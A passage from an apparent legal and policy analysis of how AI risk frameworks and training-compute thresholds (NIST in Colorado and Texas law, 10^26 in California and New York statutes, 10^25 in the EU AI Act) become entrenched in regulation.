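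1. A duty to consider it. A deployer had to run a risk-management programme that was "reasonable considering" the latest NIST framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable text, along with the deployer's size, the type of system and the sensitivity of the data. A small firm could do much less than NIST suggests and still have a reasonable programme.
2. A rebuttable presumption. If a deployer met the act's requirements, including the programme, yearly impact assessments and notices to consumers, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care, and the attorney general would have to prove otherwise. The framework mattered here only through the programme.
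3. An affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove and which defeats the case even if a violation occurred. The company must have discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. It must also have been "otherwise in compliance with" the latest NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another recognised framework at least as strict as the act.

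Only the affirmative defence treats the framework as something a company can comply with, although NIST did not write it as a set of requirements. The drafting is also odd because, read literally, the act requires a company to follow both the NIST framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001. A company that followed only the NIST framework would therefore not qualify for the defence, but one that followed a single lesser-known framework could.

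The act also treated banks as compliant if examiners supervised them under "published guidance or regulations" that imposed equivalent requirements for high-risk AI. A bank relying on SR 11-7 for this exemption would have had to argue that the guidance imposed requirements, which the federal agencies had denied in their 2021 rules.

Lawyers' summaries were simpler than the act. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* described the presumptions and the defence to clients as "strong safe harbors". Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explained that deployers could have demonstrated reasonable care by maintaining a programme consistent with the NIST framework, but the same sentence did not mention that the presumption also depended on impact assessments and notices. A compliance officer would probably remember "follow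 NIST and you are covered". Although the law never took effect, advice about it already showed the first sign of hardening, which is the loss of the caveat.

### The repeal

The 2024 act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. After complaints from business, legislators postponed it to June 30 in a special session in August 2025 (BABL AI, *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*, 2024, later updated). A working group that the governor set up in October 2025 proposed a replacement the following March, and the legislature adopted it almost word for word (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). The AI company x.AI had sued to block the 2024 act. The attorney general, Phillip Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce it while the replacement was pending (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*), and on April 27, 2026 a federal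 court temporarily barred enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026), and no court ever ruled on the NIST defence.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, removes the reference to NIST and does not mention ISO. It also drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programme and the affirmative defence. Companies must instead notify people about automated decisions, explain adverse ones, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Under the act, compliance "is not a defense" to a claim under any other law.

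Shook, Hardy & Bacon consider the loss of the affirmative defences less significant than it looks. That seems right, since the legislature also removed the duty of care that the defences mainly softened. Businesses still want certainty, though. In October 2026 Weiser's department offered to focus enforcement of the new act on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind the department and gives companies "nothing concrete to plan against". The Chamber wanted the promise written into the rules. Firms like guidance on their obligations to stay flexible, but they want promises of leniency to be binding.

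### The defence that is in force in Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) has been in force since January 1, 2026, and forbids much less than Colorado's 2024 act did. Its main bans on private companies cover building or using AI with the intent to discriminate illegally, to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to infringe constitutional rights. Unequal results between groups are not enough to prove intent to discriminate.

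Under the Texas act, a court may not find a defendant liable if the defendant discovers its own violation through feedback from other people, testing, following guidelines from state agencies, or an internal review. A defendant that relies on an internal review must also "substantially" comply with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The other three routes don't have this requirement, so a company that finds the problem by attacking its own system (red-teaming) doesn't need to follow a framework. Unlike Colorado's 2024 defence, this one doesn't expressly require the defendant to cure the violation, although a separate section bars the attorney general from suing a company that fixes it within 60 days of a notice and documents the fix.

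Other parts of the defence fit the act badly. The NIST profile is about generative AI, while the act covers all AI systems, so a company whose model only scores loan applications would presumably rely on the main NIST framework as the "other" one. The act also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", but nothing in the chapter requires it. The phrase may be left over from an earlier draft. Since most of the bans depend on intent, it is hard to see how a company would discover its own violation, unless perhaps a few employees had hidden what they were doing.

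Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*, expected many companies to face review under the act but few to be punished. The attorney general can demand descriptions of a system's purpose, data, performance metrics, known limitations and monitoring. A company that had worked through the NIST framework would have most of this on file, which may be a better reason to use the framework in Texas than the defence.

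No reported case tests the Texas defence, and one may not come soon, because only the attorney general can sue and most companies will prefer to fix a violation within the 60 days allowed. The defence would matter most where a violation cannot be cured, because the penalty is then $80,000 to $200,000 per violation.

### How a company would prove that it complied

Suppose Colorado's 2024 act had taken effect, and a landlord with 200 employees used software to score rental applicants. In an internal review, the landlord finds that the software lowers the scores of applicants with no US rental history, which excludes many recent immigrants who would have paid their rent. The landlord turns the feature off. The attorney general sues anyway over the earlier rejections, and the landlord must prove that it complied with the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

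NIST does not certify companies, so a landlord relying on the framework as a defence would probably hire a consultant. The consultant would make a spreadsheet with a row for each of the 72 subcategories and look for a document to put in every row. The company's AI policy and the name of the responsible manager would go under "govern", the vendor's description of the software under "map", and the record of the landlord switching the feature off under "manage". NIST publishes a companion Playbook of suggested actions and warns users not to treat it as a checklist, but a defendant who has to prove compliance needs something that works like a checklist.

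The row for bias testing is harder to fill, because the landlord has to show that it evaluated fairness, and a test result means little without some idea of what a good result is. The consultant could easily choose the four-fifths ratio, 0.8, because the fairness toolkits and New York's auditors already use it. The ratio would then enter Colorado housing law through a federal framework that does not contain it. This case is invented, but toolkit users did much the same with credit.

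Compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to prove, because outside auditors can certify it. They check whether the company has a working system for managing AI, including policies, assigned roles and regular reviews, but they do not certify that the software treats applicants fairly. Companies would still have had good reason to buy a certificate, because a single page is much easier to put before a judge than 72 rows of documents.

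At trial, the attorney general's expert might testify that the landlord's measuring was inadequate because the vendor had tested for race and sex bias but never for national origin bias. The landlord's expert would answer that NIST leaves the choice of tests to the organisation. Both could be right, and the judge would have no score to compare the evidence with. In the employment cases that Krieger and colleagues studied, many judges in this position accepted the existence of a procedure as proof that it worked.

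Some of this is already happening without any statute. SecureWorld's *Texas Passes Most Comprehensive AI Governance Bill* quotes advice to align with the NIST framework and be ready to show regulators "you've done your due diligence". In January 2026, while NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity was still open for comment, Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* told clients that the profile could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) made a similar prediction. If they are right, a company may one day have to explain why it did not follow a voluntary text, and a legal defence would have become something close to a duty without a vote in any legislature.

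### When NIST rewrites the text

A statute that refers to an outside document can fix the version or follow the latest one. If legislators fix it, the law may stay in force after the evidence behind it is outdated, as the four-fifths rule has. Colorado chose the "latest version" of the NIST framework in 2024, and Texas chose the "most recent version". This avoids that problem but lets a federal agency change the content of a state defence. Some state courts have objected when a legislature adopts future changes to an outside document, because doing so gives away legislative power. The objection is weaker here because NIST would be changing the terms of an optional defence and companies can use other frameworks.

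The framework may change soon, because NIST calls it a living document and is revising it. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's 2023 text lists fairness, "with harmful biases managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and it is not clear how much of that the revision will keep. If Colorado's 2024 act had survived, a company might have defended itself against a discrimination claim by following a framework from which NIST had cut much of the material on bias. The act offered a partial safeguard by letting the attorney general designate a different framework, but it did not let him take NIST's off the list.

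The Texas act also does not specify whether the "most recent" version of the framework is the one in force when the company made its mistake, when it found the mistake, or when the case reaches court. It gives companies no period to adapt after a revision, though the phrase "substantially complies" probably lets a judge excuse a company that is a few months behind the latest version.

A change to the profile's title could also cause trouble. Texas law names the profile by its full title, which includes the words "Artificial Intelligence". But NIST (2026), a draft report on attacks against machine-learning systems, uses the administration's new term, "Super Intelligence". If NIST reissues the profile under the new term, a defendant will have to persuade the court that the renamed profile is a later version of the same document. A sensible judge would accept this.

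### Good practice or paperwork

The best argument for these defences is that they give companies a reason to look for their own mistakes. A company that tests its software creates evidence that an opponent can use against it, and New York employers seem to have kept bad audits to themselves because of that risk. Colorado's 2024 defence rewarded a company for finding and fixing a problem, and the framework describes reasonably well how to look for one. The framework has no pass mark, so companies cannot tune a model to score just above it, as they can with the four-fifths ratio.

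The argument against these defences is that documents cost less to produce than fair software. The landlord could fill in all 72 rows of the spreadsheet without testing for bias by national origin, and a careless landlord could buy the same spreadsheet from the same consultant. The grievance procedures that Edelman studied had the same weakness. Large companies would also gain more than small ones, since a consultant costs about the same however many people the software scores.

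Which of these is right depends mostly on the conditions each law attaches to the defence. In Colorado the company had to discover the violation, cure it and prove compliance, so paperwork alone would not have been enough. The defence also applied only to cases brought by the attorney general, so the landlord's rejected applicants could still have sued under ordinary housing law. Texas gives paperwork more weight, because a company that finds a violation through internal review needs only to comply substantially with a framework and does not have to cure the violation. However, the Texas act forbids so little that this may rarely matter.

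Connecticut has since tried a smaller reward. Under its 2026 act on AI in employment, a court may treat anti-bias testing as a mitigating factor in a discrimination claim, but an employer cannot argue in its defence that software made the decision, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Because judges decide how much credit to give, they have a reason to ask how good the testing was. Employers get less certainty, and have to decide how much to spend on testing without knowing how much it will help in court.

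## The 10^26 training-compute figure in US law

Texas legislators gave legal weight to a framework with no pass mark. Legislators in California and New York instead adopted a numerical threshold that the Biden administration had issued as a stopgap. The threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) performed in training an AI model, a total known as training compute.

### An interim figure

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models powerful enough to threaten national security (Federal Register, 2023). Companies were to report their training plans, their safety test results, and how they protected the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work).

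The order required the department to define which models counted and to update the definition regularly. "Until such technical conditions are defined", the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. The order also used 10^26 as a temporary threshold in a passage about foreign customers who rent American computers to train models that might help with cyberattacks.

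The order gives no reason for the figure. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described 10^26 as larger than any training run so far and wrote that the threshold was meant to rise so that it would affect only a few systems. He put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Biden signed the order, at about 2 × 10^25. The drafters therefore seem to have set the threshold a few times above the compute used for the largest existing models, to cover the next generation. That is a sensible way to choose which models to examine, but the order does not connect 10^26 to a particular danger.

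In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that kept Executive Order 14110's threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

### How to estimate training compute

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the computer multiplies an input by each of the model's parameters and adds the result to a running total, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The standard estimate is therefore

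training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25.

The model's training compute is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but only a little over a third of the American figure of 10^26. To reach 10^26, its developer would have to train it on about 41 trillion tokens. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula should count only the parameters in use.

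The other method starts from the hardware. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) assumes chips that can perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second and average 40% of that speed during training. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 35 million chip-hours, or roughly 16,000 chips running for 90 days. This costs $69 million at $2 per chip-hour. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, added 50% for bugs and failed runs, bringing the total to $104 million.

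Lawmakers like the measure partly because developers know it early. A company has to budget for chips before training, but Belfield notes that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release. Compute is also hard to dispute. Experts may disagree about whether a model's answers would really help someone make a weapon, but two engineers with the same training logs should arrive at nearly the same count.

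Regulators may not have the logs, though. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the US had set up an independent technical way to check the figures companies report. People also have to agree on what to count, such as whether to include the computing used to produce synthetic training data. The California Assembly committee that reviewed SB 53 misstated the unit, describing an earlier bill's threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", a speed that would take more than 100 billion of the chips in Clark's example.

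### From one law to the next

The figure has appeared in at least five legal texts, three of which never took full effect or are no longer in force.

| Text | What 10^26 helped decide | Additional condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Which models companies had to report to the Commerce Department | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047, a California bill (2024) | Which models needed safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut them down | Over $100 million in training cost | Vetoed September 2024 |
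| Federal export rule (January 2025) | Which model weights needed an export licence | Weights not publicly available | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| SB 53, a California statute (September 2025) | Who must publish reports on models and tell the state about serious incidents | Over $500 million in revenue for the fuller duties | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, a New York statute (2025) | Who must publish safety plans and report incidents | Over $100 million in training cost, as passed in June 2025 | Signed December 2025 |

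The consequences of crossing the threshold differed a great deal, and a rough figure does less damage when crossing it only triggers a reporting requirement. Under the executive order a company had to file reports, but under the export rule it could not send its model's weights to most countries without a licence. The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025).

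In 2024, the compute and cost conditions in SB 1047 set nearly the same threshold, since Clark estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost $104 million. If computing became half as expensive, the same run would cost about $52 million and fall outside the bill. The cost condition would therefore have raised the effective compute threshold automatically as chips improved. The bill would also have let a state board update its scope by regulation.

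Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill partly because of this focus on size. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, followed it with the much narrower SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. According to the findings in the text reproduced by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That aim explains why the threshold is high, but not why it is 10^26.

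The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) comes closest to explaining the 10^26 figure. It lists three inspirations for the bill: SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and a report by a state working group. The EU uses 10^25 and the working group recommended no figure, so 10^26 apparently came from SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed and which used the same number as Biden's order.

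New York followed within three months, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that both states set the threshold at 10^26. Illinois has also enacted a law focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

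The federal government has meanwhile moved away from compute thresholds. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in 2026, calls for classified benchmarks of a model's cyber capabilities to determine whether it is a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### What the California working group advised

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on regulating the most advanced models. Its final report appeared in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, sorted possible thresholds into four types:

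- properties of the developer, such as its number of employees
- the cost of making the model, including training compute
- properties of the model, such as how well it finds software vulnerabilities
- the model's impact, such as how many businesses use it

They advised lawmakers to start with the purpose of the law. A law meant to spare start-ups could exempt small companies, and a law against misuse could require tests for dangerous abilities. Training compute doesn't directly measure company size or dangerous abilities, but lawmakers have used it as a proxy for capability, the risk of misuse or later harm.

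Bommasani and colleagues then added practical considerations, including how early a quantity can be known, how easily it can be measured and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on the first two and moderately on the third, since data centre operators may be able to confirm it. They argued for outside checks partly because of the null compliance that Wright and colleagues found among New York employers.

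The Joint California Policy Working Group concluded that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as a cheap first filter to find companies that deserve a closer look. The group also wanted thresholds that officials could update easily "to avoid ossification", including by replacing the measure itself. LawAI commented on the first draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), supporting thresholds but warning that fixed numbers are "particularly at risk of becoming obsolete".

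### Who SB 53 covers

Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Suppose two companies each train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and one earned $200 million last year while the other earned $600 million. Both must publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Only the larger company must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The two models may pose the same risk, so the revenue test mainly reflects which company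 can afford the work.

Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against ordinary measures of company size, because small developers such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing would avoid the fuller duties. But the revenue test applies only to companies that meet the compute test, so a large retailer experimenting with AI doesn't fall under the law on revenue alone. Legislators had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet objections from the bill's opponents, so it was negotiated, as the 80% threshold had been in 1971.

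The definition of compute includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good results), as well as the original training run. The developer of the 405-billion-parameter model could therefore cross the threshold by using another 6.4 × 10^25 operations to improve it, without training a new model. But a start-up that downloads a model trained with 10^26 operations and adjusts it slightly is not a frontier developer, because its own training must reach the threshold.

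### The yearly review

An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with an annual report in which the California Department of Technology recommends whether to update the definitions. The department can suggest a different number or a test based on capabilities, but the legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt it. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the review as a response to "scope creep", since more companies will cross a fixed threshold as computing improves.

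The first report is due by January 1, 2027. The California Department of Technology accepted comments until June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The state's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in August, and no recommendation had appeared by early December.

The review's terms make it likely that the department will keep a compute threshold of some size. It must aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law covers them. Tests of a model's abilities don't meet the last condition. Outsiders also couldn't verify federal officials' classified benchmarks, so California could hardly copy them. However, the department must align with any definition in a federal law or regulation that suits the purposes of SB 53. No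 such definition exists yet, so 10^26 is a placeholder, as it was in Biden's order.

### Hardening or coordination

States have good reasons to share a number. The same few companies train the largest models, and they would gain nothing from having to check their coverage against 10^26 in one state and 3 × 10^26 in another. Legislators also adopted the figure openly, after hearings, and used it much as the executive order did, to find out who was building the most powerful models. They kept a warning about its limits, stating in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

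Companies also have little reason to keep their training below the threshold. A firm competing at the frontier would not give up computing power to avoid publishing a few reports. A company cannot use staying below 10^26 as a defence if its model causes harm, because SB 53 does not provide one.

The 10^26 figure shows two signs of hardening. It outlived the order that introduced it, and lawmakers dropped the condition that made it temporary without publicly reconsidering its size. The working group examined compute as a measure, and legislators added the revenue test, but the committee justified 10^26 mostly by noting that earlier texts had used such thresholds. It also cited a projection that some models would use about 100 times as much compute in 2026 as in 2023. Starting from Belfield's figure for GPT-4, that would be 2 × 10^27, or 20 times the threshold. If the projection was about right,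 SB 53's "frontier" starts well below the actual frontier, although Belfield had described the threshold as one that would rise.

That is a mild problem while the duties are light. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a review of SB 53's first year, explains that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policies, because acting too soon "risks entrenching ineffective policies". An imprecise threshold is good enough for collecting evidence, since a company included by mistake only has to file a few extra reports.

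The duties may soon become heavier. On November 18, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for mandatory state standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and power to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations came from a different agency and are separate from the Department of Technology's review. Some of the standards would apply to all AI companies, but legislators will need to decide who faces the strictest requirements, and they could reuse the definitions already in SB 53. A number that began as a temporary trigger for reports could then determine which models the state tests and which it can shut down. It would be better to reconsider 10^26 before that happens, because companies would have much more reason to stay below it afterward.

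## The 10^25 presumption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on the most capable AI models. It presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change this figure itself, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new compute threshold. The EU figure is law rather than guidance, but it can still harden by staying in place after its evidence has gone out of date. Legislators included the update power to prevent that.

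### How the presumption works

The Act applies to providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the EU market. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must keep technical documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

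A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These are hard to judge before a model exists, so legislators added a presumption that a model has them if its training compute exceeds a threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the text as amended to July 27, 2026, still sets that threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. The count is cumulative, so later rounds of training add to it.

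The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the remaining four parts of the procedure.

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25, or of learning that the model will cross it. The Commission expects companies to estimate the total before training starts and to report it to two significant figures.
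2. The provider may try to rebut the presumption, for example with benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the leaders. It carries the burden of proof, and its extra duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't count as a rebuttal. A company that has trained its model to refuse questions about weapons still has a model with systemic risk.
3. The Commission may designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It uses criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, such as the number of parameters and how many businesses use the model, and it can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.
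4. The Commission may change the figure by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that needs no new vote on the statute. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) objects within three months, which either can extend by another three.

The 1978 agencies also wrote exceptions to the four-fifths rule in both directions, but the EU's exceptions have a procedure, so a company knows whom to write to and what evidence to send. The Commission also treats "high-impact" as a relative level of ability, so a provider could argue successfully in 2027 that a model that plainly qualified in 2024 no longer does.

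### Two softer figures in the guidelines

The Commission published those guidelines on July 18, 2025, two weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply. They are guidance, unlike Article 51, and contain two compute figures of their own. The Commission wrote in a single paragraph that the guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and that it will base its enforcement on them. Companies will mostly remember the statement about enforcement, as Parrillo's interviewees did with American guidance.

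The first figure, 10^23 operations, helps a company decide whether its model is general-purpose. The Commission's test is whether training used more than that and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The drafters started from a passage in the Act's preamble about models with at least a billion parameters trained on a lot of data. Under the standard formula, 10^23 operations is enough to train a billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens. The test is only "indicative", so a model below 10^23 still meets the Act's definition if it is unusually versatile, while one trained with 10^24 operations does not if it only transcribes speech.

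Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the consultation draft with the final text, shows that the Commission first proposed 10^22 for this figure, then raised it tenfold within three months. The Commission made the change because the smaller models it had used as examples came from universities and non-profit groups, which it decided were unrepresentative of the models the Act was meant to cover. The comparison with the statutory figure isn't entirely fair, since a draft is easier to change than a law, but it shows that officials will revise a number when given a reason and a deadline.

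The second figure applies to companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes a provider itself if it changes the model significantly, and the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

### A company near the one-third line

Suppose a software company wants to adapt the 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation for legal work. Training the original took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and a third of that is 1.2 × 10^25. The company would reach that by training the model on about 5 trillion more tokens, which would cost roughly $8 million at the chip prices Clark assumed.

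If the company stops at 1.1 × 10^25 operations, it is ordinarily not a provider. If it continues to 1.3 × 10^25, it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk, because the original was one. It must then notify the Commission, run its own evaluations and report serious incidents. The last 2 × 10^24 operations probably make little difference to how well the model drafts contracts, so a company with a flexible budget has a good reason to stop early.

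If the original developer never published its training compute and the company cannot estimate it, the Commission's fallback is a third of the statutory threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The project that was safely below the line at 1.1 × 10^25 is now at more than three times the new limit, although neither the model nor the work has changed. The company also has a reason to accept any generous estimate of the original model's compute, since a higher estimate raises the limit.

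A smaller original model creates a different problem. Suppose it took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the statutory figure, and an outside company adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. If the original developer had done the extra training, it would have had to notify the Commission, because all the compute a provider uses on its own model counts toward one total. The outside company used less than a third of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the guidelines. On a literal reading, the model is above 10^25 and nobody has to report it. The Commission could still depart from its one-third test, which is only indicative, or designate the model.

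Cases like these may be rare for now. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently reach the one-third threshold and called the test forward-looking. It chose a ratio so that companies modifying small models would be treated the same as those modifying large ones.

### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25. It found another 22 that it believes are below the line but could not rule out. The newest models on the list date from about the middle of 2025, so the number today must be higher. Sorting the 33 by the year in which developers announced them gives this picture:

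| Announced | Models at or above 10^25 | Examples, with estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25), Inflection-2 (1.0 × 10^25) |
| 2024 | 17 | Mistral Large (1.1 × 10^25), Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) |
| First half of 2025 | 12 | Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) |

When EU legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023, four models exceeded its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. By mid-2025 the largest training run on the list, for xAI's Grok-3, had used 46 times that amount. Inflection-2 is still above the threshold, although by mid-2025 it was hardly among the most advanced models.

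These counts are estimates, because many developers don't publish their training details. For some models, Epoch AI worked backwards from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in tests on models with known compute. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which had used 7.9 × 10^24. An outsider relying on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the Act's 10^25 threshold.

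Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median forecast of about 30 models above the higher American threshold of 10^26 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The range for 2027 is 10 to 80, depending on how fast investment grows. All of these models would also exceed 10^25, so the EU should expect at least as many above its own threshold. The paper concludes that regulators with a fixed threshold would need either much more capacity or a threshold that changes over time.

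### Why the same number means something different each year

Leading developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold falls further behind them. They also keep finding better algorithms, so a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Epoch AI cites estimates of this progress that range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, which compounds to between 6 and 150 times over three years. A developer in 2026 might therefore match a 10^25 model from 2023 with between 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 operations. The lower figure is below even the 10^23 threshold in the guidelines.

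These two trends point to opposite corrections. If the aim is to follow the most advanced models, as the Act's definition suggests, the Commission should raise the figure. If the aim is to catch every model above a certain level of danger, the Commission should lower it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes using compute limits to halt dangerous training runs, is closer to the second aim. Under its proposal, experts would adjust the limit whenever a new model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models had needed. That would give the Commission a definite trigger for using its power to update the figure, but somebody would have to choose the tests, and developers could train for them.

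Developers can also get more capability without using more training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reports that Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways in which a company could stay under a compute threshold and still have a highly capable model:

- Fine-tune a smaller model that somebody has already trained.
- Reuse components of existing models.
- Expand an existing model, which avoids the cost of training a large one from scratch.
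- Spend far more compute than usual when running the finished model.

All four are ordinary ways to save money or improve results, so a provider can use them without trying to evade the law. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, raises similar difficulties. The Commission has closed part of the gap by interpreting "a single model" broadly. A provider that fine-tunes its own model can't restart the compute count at zero, and the same seems to apply if it merges or distills the model. The one-third test leaves more of the gap open when the work passes from one company to another.

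The last item on the list is the hardest to fit into the Act because running a model, which engineers call inference, is not training. Suppose a model solves a difficult programming problem in one attempt out of ten. If a user lets it try 20 times and tests each answer automatically, the chance of at least one success rises to about 88%, if the attempts are independent. In practice they are not fully independent, so the gain is smaller, but the user still gains ability without adding to the training total. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses more computing to answer.

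His survey found that neither the EU's threshold nor Biden's revoked executive order addressed inference. Developers are now running models on a much larger scale. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

A threshold for inference would be difficult to design. The developer doesn't know before release how much computing its customers will use, and a regulator that wanted to find out would have to look at individual requests, which affects users' privacy. Ansari rated twenty possible ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models and found that the technology for fifteen of them already existed in commercial products. This is encouraging only if the companies running the models cooperate, because he judged none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that was running a model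 itself.

### The power the Commission had not used

By the summer of 2025, France and Germany were pushing the Commission to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. France had a direct interest because Epoch AI's list includes two models from Mistral, the leading French developer, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states at a meeting on September 18, 2025. It preferred to change the threshold through its delegated power rather than in a broader package of changes to EU digital law.

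Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues, who wrote a detailed framework for defining and updating the EU threshold, recommended 10^26 with periodic reviews. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates of training compute for 25 of its 33 models. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have removed the presumption from 23 of them, including both Mistral models and Llama 3.1 405B, and kept it for only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. Supporters of the increase could fairly say that most of the 23 were no longer near the frontier. Opponents could reply that the frontier had moved because models had become more dangerous, and that older models were no safer just because larger ones now existed.

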